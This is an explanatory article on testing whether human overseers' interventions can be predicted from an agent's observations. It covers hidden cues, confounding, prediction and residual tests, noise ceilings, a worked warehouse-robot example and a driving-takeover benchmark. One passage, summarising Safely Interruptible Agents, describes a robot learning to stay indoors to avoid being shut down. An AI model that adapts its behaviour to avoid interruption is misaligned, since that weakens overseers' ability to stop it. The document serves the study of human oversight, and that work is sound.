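# Testing whether human interventions are predictable from an agent's own observations

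## What the tests are meant to detect

Learning from human intervention is a way of training robots, vehicles and software agents. A person, the overseer, watches the agent work and intervenes when it is about to do something unacceptable, by stopping the agent, blocking a single action, correcting it or taking over the controls. Engineers train on the record of these interventions because it shows what people will not accept in the situations the agent encounters.

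An agent can safely learn from the record of interventions only if the overseer acted on things the agent can also observe. Suppose a warehouse supervisor stops a mobile robot after hearing a shout from behind a shelf. The robot has a camera but no microphone. Its log contains an empty aisle, a normal speed and a stop, along with a hundred other empty aisles where the supervisor let it drive on. A model trained on this log will either assign every empty aisle the same small chance of a stop or link the stop to something that happened to be in the picture, such as a yellow pallet. Either way, the model won't help the robot the next time somebody is standing behind a shelf.

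The shout is a hidden cue, which is information that affects the overseer's decision but is absent from the agent's observations. The agent's observations are whatever its policy (the rule that turns inputs into actions) receives as input. Researchers can check a log for hidden cues in several ways. The conclusions a check can support depend on how the interventions were used and on what else the cue affected.

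### How interventions become training data

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combines the main uses of human intervention in one scheme. A human watches an agent play an Atari video game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, the human substitutes a safe one and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty. The scheme also stores each state and action with a label for whether the human blocked the action. A classifier trained on those labels later takes over the blocking.

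That classifier is an intervention model, which predicts whether the overseer will intervene. Engineers can use it to filter the agent's actions. They can also use it as a cost model by treating its output as a score for how bad a state or action is.

An agent can learn from penalties for interventions without a separate model. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. This can work even when the overseer's own actions are poor. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car can still learn to avoid the situations that led there, even though the braking is a poor example of driving. The timing of interventions must be informative, however, so *RLIF* assumes that the overseer is more likely to step in when the agent takes a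 bad action.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) model this kind of overseer as a function φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention given the state s and the action a. If each emergency stop gives a reward of −1, the expected reward for taking a in s is −φ(s, a). Their experiments also include overseers who react late, so they do not treat the formula as a full description of people. φ can account for a shout only if the shout is part of s, and an agent that sees less than s learns an average over whatever is missing.

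The remaining use is the corrective demonstration, where the overseer takes the controls and the policy learns to imitate what the person did. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) includes a stretch of behaviour in its correction dataset only if the human is acting at every step. This leaves out the moments when the overseer saw no reason to act, so testing whether interventions are predictable requires the full log. Many systems combine several uses. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two in its survey of earlier work. One robot system treats takeovers both as corrective labels and as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot, and another stores them both alongside its demonstrations and in the general pool of experience.

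Human interventions can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody intends them to teach it anything. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors permanently. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if the shutdowns would never happen again, because they are not part of the task. If an engineer does want the robot to learn from the shutdowns, a robot with a rain sensor could learn to stay in on wet days, but one without a sensor can only learn that going out is worth less on average.

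### When a hidden cue does damage

Four variables are enough to describe the problem. O is the agent's observations, plus the action it is about to take if the overseer judges that action. U is the hidden cue. I is 1 if an intervention occurs and 0 if not. Y is the outcome the agent learns from, such as a collision or progress on the task.

In the causal graph, an arrow runs from O to I because the overseer watches what the agent does. Arrows also run from O and I to Y, because the aisle, the speed, and whether the robot is stopped all affect what happens next. The damage depends on which variables U directly affects.

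Sometimes neither I nor Y depends on U once O is known. For example, someone shouts while stepping into the aisle in full view of the camera. The log doesn't record the shout, but the camera shows the person and the supervisor would have stopped the robot anyway, so no relevant information is missing.

A cue can also affect I alone. For example, the supervisor might stop the robot to take a phone call that has no bearing on whether the aisle is dangerous. Such stops add noise to the record, so an analyst needs more data to estimate the effect of stopping, but they don't bias the estimate. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide for medical researchers who model which patients receive a treatment, recommends leaving out variables that affect only the treatment, because they can inflate the variance of the estimated effect. These stops are a bigger problem for a cost model,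 which counts them as evidence of harm.

Hidden confounding arises when U affects both I and Y. If the shout comes from a person whose foot is near the wheel, stops will cluster at dangerous moments that look the same to the robot as safe ones. An analyst who compares stopped with unstopped runs in identical-looking aisles is then comparing dangerous aisles with safe ones. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down for ice that is not visible. The ice affects both the drivers' speed and how the car handles, but a car that learns from these drivers without the forecast has no direct sign of the ice.

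The exact condition for safety uses the outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) that would follow if someone set I to 1 or to 0. There is no hidden confounding if, given O, these potential outcomes are independent of the I that actually occurred:

Y(i) ⊥ I | O, for i = 0 and i = 1.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) states the same condition for a robot's logged actions and its recorded history. If the condition holds, and the log contains both choices in comparable situations, the outcomes that follow an action in the log have the same distribution as those that would follow if someone imposed the action. The paper points out that information the robot lacks, such as an object's mass or friction, causes confounding and breaks the condition only if whoever chose the action used that information. For those cases, it lists three possible remedies, which are randomising exploration, logging the missing inputs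 and making extra modelling assumptions.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log alone cannot show whether an action caused the outcome. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a demonstrator who sees Z always chooses the action A = Z. In the first world the outcome is Y = A, so the action determines it. In the second the outcome is Y = Z, so the action has no effect. Both worlds produce the same log, half of it (0, 0) and half of it (1, 1), so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Setting A to 1 regardless of Z would, because the outcome would then be 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second. If A is the intervention, the first world corresponds to the supervisor's phone call and the second to hidden confounding.

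Who could see the cue also matters. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert sees from those hidden from both expert and learner. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using seasonal patterns and events that the dataset lacks. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know them at the time, so the costs don't influence their judgement.

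The difference matters a lot to an overseer. A patch of oil that neither the supervisor nor the camera can see may make the robot skid, but it cannot prompt the supervisor to stop the robot. It makes outcomes less certain, and the supervisor's decisions carry no information about it. If the supervisor stops the robot because of a shout that only they hear, the stop is evidence that something is wrong outside the camera's view. Such private information makes interventions worth collecting, but it also confounds them. The division is not complete, because in the model of Shao and colleagues the variable hidden from everyone still alters the recorded action, as the operating costs alter the price. The warehouse equivalent would be damp air that makes a wireless stop button fail on days when the floor is also slippery.

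Even an overseer with no private information is not fully predictable. Two people watching the same scene may step in at different moments, and the same person's timing may vary from day to day. This is overseer noise, the variation that remains when everything the overseer perceived is held fixed. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), a small study of when people would step in on software agents, recommends treating the timing as a distribution over many annotators instead of a single correct answer. An intervention that nobody could have predicted from O may therefore come from a hidden cue or from noise, which need different remedies.

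### Three kinds of test

A prediction test measures how much of the overseer's behaviour the agent's observations account for. An analyst trains an intervention model on part of the log, with O as input and I as the target, and scores it on the rest. To prevent leakage, the input has to end before the intervention begins. A model that receives the brake pressure during a takeover, for example, would detect the takeover rather than predict it. A high score means that O contains most of what drove the decisions. A low score is harder to interpret, because it could equally result from a hidden cue, overseer noise, a weak model or too little data.

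A residual test checks whether the residual, which is I minus the predicted probability, is related to anything that matters. If the model gave a stop a probability of 0.1 and the stop happened, the residual is 0.9; if it did not happen, the residual is −0.1. The residual should be related to how dangerous the moment was if it reflects a confounding cue, but not if it is pure overseer noise. However, the intervention can also affect the outcome directly, through the arrow from I to Y. A stopped robot rarely runs into anything, so surprising stops will go with fewer collisions even if no cue is hidden. The analyst therefore needs an outcome that the intervention could not have changed, or some moments when chance decided whether the intended act went ahead. A conditional independence test is a formal way to check for the relationship, and if the cue is known, the analyst can calculate how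 much of the variance it explains.

Probes for spurious features examine the trained model instead of the log. They test whether an intervention or cost model depends on the overseer's reasons or on observed features that merely accompanied them, and whether it will keep working when later situations differ from those in training (a distribution shift). *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) retells a standard example in which a car learns to brake whenever the brake light on its dashboard is on. The car scores very well on recorded drives but badly on the road, and covering the light improves its driving. The paper distinguishes this from the case of a human driver who hears honking that visual sensors miss. In one of the simulated tasks in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot crosses a maze where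 wind disturbs its compass. Policies that treat the compass reading as accurate turn into walls when the wind changes direction.

The learner can observe both the brake light and the compass, so a model can fail a probe even when no cue is hidden. Hidden cues can also lead to such failures, however. When the real reason for a stop is missing from O, training favours whatever in O happened to coincide with it, which is how a model learns to treat the yellow pallet as a warning sign.

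### Reading a prediction score

The base rate, the share of cases in which an intervention occurs, is usually low, so accuracy is a poor measure. In the web-browsing data of *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people intervened at 14.7% of steps. A predictor that always answers "no intervention" would be right 85.3% of the time on this data but would detect none of the interventions.

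Two other measures assess how well a model ranks the cases. AUROC, which medical papers often call the c-statistic, is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment without one. It is 0.5 for a chance ranking and 1 for a perfect one. AUPRC summarises precision, the share of flagged moments that were interventions, as the threshold is lowered to catch more interventions. An uninformative model has an AUPRC of about the base rate of interventions.

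Suppose a model ranks ten moments by risk, and the two that are interventions come first and fourth. The model correctly orders 14 of the 16 pairs of one intervention and one quiet moment, so AUROC is 0.875. AUPRC is often computed as the average of the precision at each intervention, which here is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second. That gives 0.75, against a base rate of 0.2. If ten quiet moments replace each one at the same place in the ranking, the interventions rank first and twenty-second out of 82. AUROC is still 0.875, but AUPRC falls to 0.55 and the base rate to 0.024.

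| | 2 interventions in 10 moments | 2 interventions in 82 moments |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| AUPRC | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The model now raises many more false alarms for each intervention it catches, and only AUPRC reflects the change. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) warns for this reason that ROC plots can mislead readers when positive cases are rare. AUPRC is itself hard to interpret unless the base rate is reported with it.

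Medicine has long used such scores, since a model of which patients get a treatment is an intervention model with the doctor as overseer. *Utility of automated data-adaptive propensity score method for confounding by indication* compares models of the choice between two procedures, using different sets of records. Every model with information on the patient's surgical risk reached an AUROC of at least 0.94, while the models without it reached at most 0.80. The doctors plainly acted on surgical risk, but the researchers could see the gap only because they had that information to add. Someone with only the poorer records would have seen a respectable score and had no way to tell from it that surgical risk was missing.

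*Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) cites two earlier studies in which AUROC did not indicate whether an important confounder was missing from the model. Austin's own simulations tested a milder fault, a missing interaction between two recorded variables. The faulty model had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the correct model. Low predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for hidden confounding, because an inconsistent overseer can lower the score without any confounding, and a hidden cue that decides only a few dangerous moments can leave the score high.

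## A constructed overseer whose hidden cue is known

An invented example in which every probability is known lets us check whether a test for a hidden cue gives the right answer. We can't check this with a real log, because nobody knows how much of the overseer's behaviour came from such a cue.

In the warehouse example, suppose the robot's observation O is fixed at an empty aisle and a normal speed. At each such moment, somebody shouts from behind the shelf with probability 0.1, independently of the other moments. U is 1 if there is a shout and 0 otherwise. Overseer A hears the shouts, and intervenes with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. Overseer B wears ear defenders and intervenes with probability 0.18 in both cases.

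### Two overseers with the same record

Overseer A intervenes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the same as B, so the best prediction from O is 0.18 for both. The residual is 0.82 when an intervention happens and −0.18 when it doesn't, and its variance is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476 for both overseers. The probability of a yes-or-no event determines its whole distribution, so the two logs are statistically identical, and neither a larger model nor a longer log would help tell the overseers apart.

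*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty with expert forecasts. One imaginary expert's forecasts combine a recorded feature, an unrecorded feature and random error, while another's combine only the recorded feature and random error. The first expert has information that no algorithm trained on the recorded feature could supply, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall.

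The difference between A and B lies in what makes up the 0.1476. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

Var(I | O) = Var(E[I | O, U] | O) + E[Var(I | O, U) | O]

The first term measures how much the probability of an intervention changes with the hidden cue. The second is the average overseer noise. For A, the probability is 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0.1 otherwise, with a mean of 0.18, so the first term is 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.0576. The second is 0.09, because the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 with or without a shout. For B, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.1476. The shouts account for 39% of A's residual variance and none of B's.

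Cell biologists use the same decomposition. Cells with the same genes contain different amounts of a given molecule, partly because the chemistry inside each cell is random and partly because the cells differ in ways that affect it. Sequencing usually destroys the cell, so researchers get one measurement from each. *Pathway dynamics can delineate the sources of transcriptional noise in gene expression* (Ham, Jackson and Stumpf, 2021) proves that such measurements cannot, in general, reveal which source the variation came from. A gene that switches on in random bursts in identical cells can produce exactly the same distribution of molecule counts as a steadily active gene in cells that differ.

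### Evidence that separates them

The first four rows below describe how the two overseers behave at the fixed observation. The rest are quantities an analyst could measure by collecting data beyond the log.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Residual variance | 0.1476 | 0.1476 |
| Part due to U | 0.0576 | 0 |
| Part due to overseer noise | 0.09 | 0.1476 |
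| P(U = 1), given an intervention | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| P(U = 1), given no intervention | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| Residual correlation, two live overseers | 0.39 | 0 |
| Residual correlation, one live and one on replay | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who already suspects that shouts matter can test this most directly by installing a microphone for a while. Half of A's interventions will coincide with a shout (0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5), compared with about 1.2% of the moments when A lets the robot drive on (0.1 × 0.1 / 0.82). For B, 10% of both interventions and non-interventions will coincide with a shout. Auditing a hundred stops and a hundred non-stops would usually be enough to show the difference.

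These shares also determine how far off a risk estimate based on the log will be. Suppose a robot that nobody stops has a collision 50% of the time if somebody is shouting and 1% of the time otherwise. With no overseer, it would collide in 5.9% of these moments. The rate is also 5.9% among the moments when B let it drive on, but only 1.6% among those when A did, because A stopped the robot at most of the dangerous ones. An engineer who used A's log to decide whether the robot could work unsupervised would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

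A second overseer can provide evidence even if nobody has any idea what the cue might be. Let two A-type overseers watch the same robot live, each with a stop button that records a decision without showing it to the other. Their decisions vary together as follows:

Cov(I₁, I₂ | O) = Cov(E[I₁ | O, U], E[I₂ | O, U] | O) + E[Cov(I₁, I₂ | O, U) | O]

If their noise is independent, the last term is zero. Both respond to U in the same way, so the remaining term is the variance due to U, 0.0576. Dividing by 0.1476 gives a correlation of 0.39. Of a hundred such moments, both would intervene in about nine, compared with about three for two B-type overseers, whose residuals are uncorrelated. Residuals let the analyst pool moments with different observations, whereas raw decisions would correlate simply because both people stop the robot when it is visibly about to hit something.

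Ham and colleagues describe the equivalent in biology, where researchers put two copies of a reporter gene into the same cell and measure how their outputs vary together. In simulations of 500 cells at a time, where the noise from differences between cells was 0.20, the method's estimates of that noise averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

The second overseer could also watch only the agent's recorded feed. A silent recording contains no information about the shouts, so the correlation with the live overseer drops to 0 even if both are A-type. If the person on replay takes the silence to mean that nobody is shouting, their intervention rate will also drop, from 0.18 to 0.10. If shouts are the cue, adding sound to the recording should restore the correlation, so replay can test one candidate cue at a time. The recording must match what the agent's policy receives. If the policy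 uses small, blurred images and the person sees sharp video, details that the agent cannot observe will count as part of O.

### When overseers share habits

The two-overseer comparison depends on the assumption of independent noise:

P(I₁, I₂ | O, U) = P(I₁ | O, U) × P(I₂ | O, U)

Statisticians who combine labels from many annotators often make a similar assumption. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it for the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method from the 1970s, in which annotators' answers are independent given the true label. The assumption is easy to break. If a B-type overseer copies a B-type colleague 39% of the time and decides alone otherwise, their residuals will correlate at 0.39 even if neither hears a shout. Separate rooms would prevent copying, but would not prevent correlation if both people become impatient towards the end of a shift, or if the same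 instructor taught them to make an occasional precautionary stop at a set time.

Habits based on something the agent can observe are different. If two overseers both distrust yellow pallets, a good intervention model would learn this from O and leave no correlation in the residuals. A weak model would fail to learn it, and the remaining correlation would look like a hidden cue. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) derives the correlation between judges from five parameters, which cover the cues available, the weight judges give them and how reliable the judges are. Two people can therefore agree because they weigh the same visible evidence in the same way.

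High accuracy doesn't guarantee independence either. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes this point about labels from language models, and suggests using models from different families because errors are more likely to correlate within a family. For overseers, the equivalent would be recruiting people from different sites with different training. If their decisions still correlate when they watch live but not when they watch a replay, shared habits are a less likely explanation.

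### How predictable an overseer can be

A low prediction score is easier to interpret if the analyst knows the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach. Psychologists estimate it by asking people to judge the same thing more than once. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains the reasoning behind this design: inconsistent answers to identical stimuli must come from noise inside the person.

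*How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012) applies it to a task in which people decide whether a string of letters is a Dutch word. Each of 39 participants saw 500 strings and then saw the same 500 again, usually several weeks later. They gave the same answer about 83% of the time, and the paper concludes that even a perfect model could predict only 83% to 91% of their answers. Consistency was 90% for non-words but only 76% for words, and it was close to chance for the rarest words.

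The range comes from a formula in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*. If people agree with themselves on a share x of repeated trials, the best possible model agrees with them on a share between x and (1 + √(2x − 1))/2. The upper limit applies if every item is equally uncertain. The lower limit applies if people always give the same answer on some items and guess on the rest.

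For two B-type overseers, x is 0.705, so the best possible model is right between 70.5% and 82% of the time. A predictor that always answers "no intervention" is right 82% of the time, so no model can do better. For two A-type overseers who both hear the shouts, x is 0.82 and the range is 82% to 90%. The same predictor still scores 82%, but a model given the shouts as input would reach 90%. Agreement between two people does not show where in the range the ceiling lies, but more judgements can.

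*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses many judgements per item to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. If p is the share of people who say yes to an item, the best classifier gives the majority answer and is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all items. For overseer A it is 0.10 if the classifier knows U and 0.18 if it does not, while for B it is 0.18 either way. For a set of small pictures of clothing, the estimated Bayes error was 3.48%. A standard neural network scored against the same people's labels had an error of 3.85%, so a better model could improve on it only slightly.

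Such a ceiling applies only to what the judges saw. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, one network's error was lower than the estimated Bayes error, the lowest error theoretically possible. Ishida and colleagues attribute this to the labels. About 50 people had judged each picture after it was shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from a search for larger images. When the researchers scored the network against labels from the people who saw the small pictures, its error was equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. For the robot, judgements made on replay give the ceiling for the agent's observations, and judgements made live give the ceiling for everything the overseer perceives. The gap between the two is what hidden cues could contribute, provided people otherwise behave the same in both settings.

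An estimate can also treat private information as noise. Ishida and colleagues put the Bayes error of acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 6.8% and 9.6% from 2017 to 2023. They treat the final decision as a random draw with a probability given by the reviewers' scores, so anything else the decision-maker knew about a paper counts as irreducible error.

The estimate is too low when there are few judges. With two B-type judgements per moment, it would average 0.148 instead of 0.18. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias shrinks quickly if most items are clear-cut. For an animals-or-not version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per image, the paper proves an upper bound of 0.0028 on the bias, compared with 0.557 under the earlier bound.

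Correlation also has a ceiling, which *SCRIBE* (2026) calculates as the square root of the intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently different people rate the same item. For A-type overseers the intraclass correlation is 0.39, so a model that predicted the exact probability of each intervention would correlate at only 0.62 with one overseer's decisions, and at 0.91 with the average of eight overseers. The people in *SCRIBE* were about as consistent as these overseers when they rated items out of context (0.40 for single ratings) and less consistent in context (0.25 to 0.27).

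### An observed stand-in for the cue

We now add a feature Z that the robot can see, where Z = 1 if there is a yellow pallet in the aisle and Z = 0 if there isn't. Workers who restock the far side of the shelf tend to leave a pallet there, so Z = 1 in 95% of cases with a shout and Z = 0 in 95% of cases without one. Overseer A ignores pallets.

A pallet is present at 14% of moments, and a shout accompanies 68% of these. A therefore intervenes with probability 0.64 when there is a pallet and 0.10 when there isn't. A model that uses Z explains 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.538² ≈ 0.035 of the variance, out of the 0.0576 due to U. Using Z raises the model's AUROC at this observation from 0.5 to 0.72, and its AUPRC from the base rate of 0.18 to 0.41.

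The improvement makes the dependence on U harder to detect. An engineer who sees the better scores might conclude that the robot now observes most of what the overseer acts on, but A's decisions still depend entirely on the shouts and on noise. The residuals of two live A-type overseers now correlate at 0.20 instead of 0.39. If the pallet matched the shout 99% of the time, the correlation would be only 0.06, and the analyst would need about a thousand paired moments to distinguish it from chance.

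Suppose the warehouse then starts leaving pallets in its aisles at random, still at 14% of moments. The model continues to predict 0.64 with a pallet and 0.10 without, but the true rate is now 0.18 in both cases. Its AUROC returns to 0.5. Its mean squared error rises from 0.113 in training to 0.182, worse than the 0.148 it would have had without Z. If an engineer uses the model to stop the robot whenever the predicted probability exceeds 0.5, the robot will stop at 14% of the moments with a shout, down from 95%.

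Training worked as intended. Among all functions of O and Z, the conditional expectation E[I | O, Z] has the lowest mean squared error on data like the training data, and it depends on the pallet. Shao and colleagues use the same kind of expectation, conditioned on the agent's history, as the target for a learner that cannot see everything the expert sees. A better optimiser or more data from the same warehouse would only make the model's use of Z more precise. The engineer needs either a measurement of U or data in which pallets and shouts occur separately. Probes for spurious features are also meant to supply such data.

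But removing every stand-in would be a mistake. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that features which carry information about a hidden confounder can improve predictions in new conditions, even if they don't cause the outcome. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input within each environment, but a model without such a feature learns the opposite. Adding an informative stand-in improves the predictions.

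The type of shift explains the difference. Reddy and colleagues study cases where the hidden variable becomes more or less common but its relationship to the observed variables stays the same. If shouts become three times as common in the warehouse but pallets still match them 95% of the time, the model with Z has a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.250 for the model without it. A stand-in therefore helps as long as its link to the hidden cue lasts, and there is no way to tell from the training log how long that will be.

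### Other sources of residuals

Besides overseer noise and hidden cues, a large residual can come from an intervention model that is too weak to find a pattern present in O. To check, an analyst can ask two people to watch the same replay separately. Both see only O, so a correlation between their residuals means either that the model has missed something observable or that the two people share habits. The analyst can also show one person the same recordings twice. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* did this with five people who judged visual patterns, training its models on 3,000 images and testing them on 1,000 that each person saw twice. For two of the three kinds of model, agreement with the person was within about 0.02 of the person's agreement with themselves, so there was little sign that those models were too weak.

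Missing history can look like a hidden cue if the overseer remembers a swerve from ten seconds ago and the model receives only the current frame. Adding earlier observations and seeing whether the score improves tests for this, as later work with robot arms illustrates. History can also carry traces of the hidden cue U. If a shout usually lasts for several seconds, a stop a moment ago makes another one more likely, and the assumption that moments are independent no longer holds. Shao and colleagues use such traces to recover part of what only the expert could see. The agent therefore benefits from what the improved score reveals only if its policy also receives the history.

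Differences between overseers add variance when the log doesn't record who was on duty. If a strict supervisor who intervenes at a rate of 0.28 and a lenient one who intervenes at a rate of 0.08 work equal numbers of shifts, the overall rate is again 0.18 and the residual variance is again 0.1476, of which 0.01 comes from the difference between the supervisors. Adding the overseer's identity to the model will reveal this difference. It can also cause confounding if a manager assigns the strict supervisor to the more dangerous shifts.

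*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) shows how to calculate a ceiling when people disagree. The average response of all participants gives an upper bound on how well one model can predict each of them, and the average without the person being predicted gives a lower bound. Treating all such disagreement as error is risky. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted the Dawid–Skene model to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, with dozens of raters per conversation. The model assumes one true answer for each conversation, so it counted genuine differences of opinion as rater incompetence. It estimated that raters recognised safe conversations only 50% to 61% of the time.

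Some labels are mistimed because people take time to react. If a supervisor presses the button a second after seeing a problem, the log pairs the intervention with an aisle that may already look normal. Drivers who take over from an automated car have the same delay. An analyst can test for this by pairing each intervention with earlier and earlier observations. If the score peaks at a gap of about a second, this suggests that part of the residual came from mistimed labels. Delays also weaken the two-overseer comparison, since two people who hear the same shout may press their buttons half a second apart. Comparing decisions within windows of a few seconds avoids counting this as disagreement.

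## Drivers taking over from driving automation

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed, but the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. Here the driver is the overseer, the automation is the agent, and a takeover is an intervention. Researchers have published two large collections of takeovers from everyday driving, with recordings of the seconds before each one.

Researchers can use these recordings to run the prediction test on real overseers, but leakage is a serious problem because the car often logs the driver's pedal or steering input before the automation switches off.

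### The BATON benchmark

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 565 drives by 150 people, totalling 162 hours and 1,793 takeovers. Volunteers recorded the drives with a windscreen-mounted device running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In 96% of the takeovers, openpilot had been steering while the car's own cruise control managed the speed.

The device has one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. It also logs the speed, steering and pedals from the car's internal network, the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, motion sensor readings, and openpilot's estimates of whether the driver is distracted. The researchers replaced the GPS coordinates with descriptions of the route, such as the speed limit and how close the next junction is. Here, the agent's observations are this whole sensor record over the last few seconds, which is more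 than most driving policies would receive. If takeovers can't be predicted from the full record, no part of it is enough to predict them either.

The main test set contains only drivers who are not in the training set, so a model can't score well by learning the habits of particular drivers. On one version of the takeover task, XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, had an AUPRC of 0.532 when it trained on earlier drives by the test drivers and 0.479 when it trained only on other drivers.

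Each example is a five-second window of recording that ends while the automation is on, and the model predicts whether the driver will take over in the next three seconds. Positive examples end at half-second steps up to a takeover. Negative examples have no change of control during those three seconds or in the two seconds before or after them.

BATON has two takeover tasks, detection and anticipation. In detection, the window may include the start of the driver's own action, whereas in anticipation it must end before the driver acts.

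### Removing the leaks

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) classifies inputs that are proxies for the outcome as a form of leakage. A car's log contains many such inputs, and BATON removes them in stages.

The first stage withholds four variables about the automation. Two are flags showing whether the automatic steering and the cruise control are on, and BATON uses them to define a takeover. One flag alone had an AUPRC of 0.332, against a base rate of 0.120, probably because BATON counts the automation as on until both functions are off, and one can switch off before the other. The other two variables, the state of the speed controller and the acceleration it commands, predicted nothing on their own, and the researchers removed them as a precaution.

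Detection uses the data as it stands at this point. For anticipation, the researchers also withhold six channels that show whether the driver is using the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel, and how hard. Braking would still show in the car's speed, so the researchers look for the driver's first input in the three seconds before each takeover, and keep a positive window only if it ends at least one second before that input.

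Suppose a driver touches the brake half a second before the automation switches off. In the detection task, windows can end anywhere in the last three seconds, so some will include the braking. In the anticipation task, windows must end between 3 and 1.5 seconds before the switch-off. If the driver had instead gripped the wheel firmly enough to register 2.5 seconds before the switch-off, no window would qualify and the takeover would be excluded from the test. This filter leaves 92 of the 217 takeovers in the test set.

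The XGBoost model receives summaries of each signal over the window, such as its average, range and slope. Its scores fall as the leaks close:

| Inputs and windows | AUPRC | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 0.520 | 0.120 |
| Four automation variables withheld (detection) | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| Six driver-input channels also withheld, windows end at least 1 s before the driver's first input (anticipation) | 0.056 | 0.035 |

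The lower base rate in the last row explains only part of the fall. If a threshold still flagged the same shares of positive and negative windows, its precision would drop from 0.478 at a base rate of 0.120 to about 0.20 at a base rate of 0.035. Most of the model's success at detection therefore came from the driver's action or the final second before it.

Windows from the same takeover overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. Wang and colleagues also score each takeover once, using its highest-scoring window. On this measure, XGBoost's AUPRC was 0.379 for detection (95% confidence interval 0.315 to 0.441) and 0.026 for anticipation (0.019 to 0.041). Even with only 92 takeovers, the gap is wide enough to show that anticipation is much harder. It is less clear how far the model is above chance, because the paper gives no base rate for this measure and the 0.035 in the table applies to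 windows.

A warning system based on XGBoost that allowed one false alarm per hour would catch 28% of takeovers in the detection task and none in the anticipation task. With added data on the driver's posture, it would anticipate two of the 92 takeovers.

The study also tested openpilot's own disengagement predictor, which estimates the chance that the driver is about to switch the automation off. The necessary logs were available for five test drives with 30 takeovers. The predictor had an AUPRC of 0.293 for detection, compared with 0.771 for XGBoost on the same windows and a base rate of 0.12. XGBoost had the driver's pedal and steering signals, so its higher score doesn't mean it was better at foreseeing takeovers. Only three takeovers in these drives qualified for anticipation, and no method clearly beat chance on them.

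### Whether information is missing

The researchers tried several ways to improve on 0.056. Using a minute of history instead of five seconds raised XGBoost's score to 0.068, and adding summaries of the driver's posture from the cabin video raised it to 0.070. A neural network that received a minute of both videos, the posture data and the car's signals scored 0.061. It reached 0.070 when it was also trained to imitate a model that had access to the driver's inputs.

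The same methods worked on detection, so Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to missing information rather than the choice of model. They consider better sensing of the driver the most plausible remedy.

But success at detection is weak evidence for this. A model can detect a takeover from a pressed brake pedal without predicting whether a van is about to pull out. It might detect takeovers perfectly and still fail at that prediction, even with the van in full view.

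Some results suggest that the models or the training data were also a limitation. Adding features from a video model that predicts what happens next lowered XGBoost's anticipation score from 0.056 to 0.049 with one version of the features and 0.043 with another. Extra inputs can't lower the best achievable score, since an ideal model would ignore any that didn't help. XGBoost probably fitted chance patterns in a small sample, because the filter keeps only about 40% of takeovers, which leaves roughly 500 for training. Features of the same kind improved predictions of when drivers would switch the automation on, raising the score from 0.236 to 0.335, so they contain some information about drivers' decisions.

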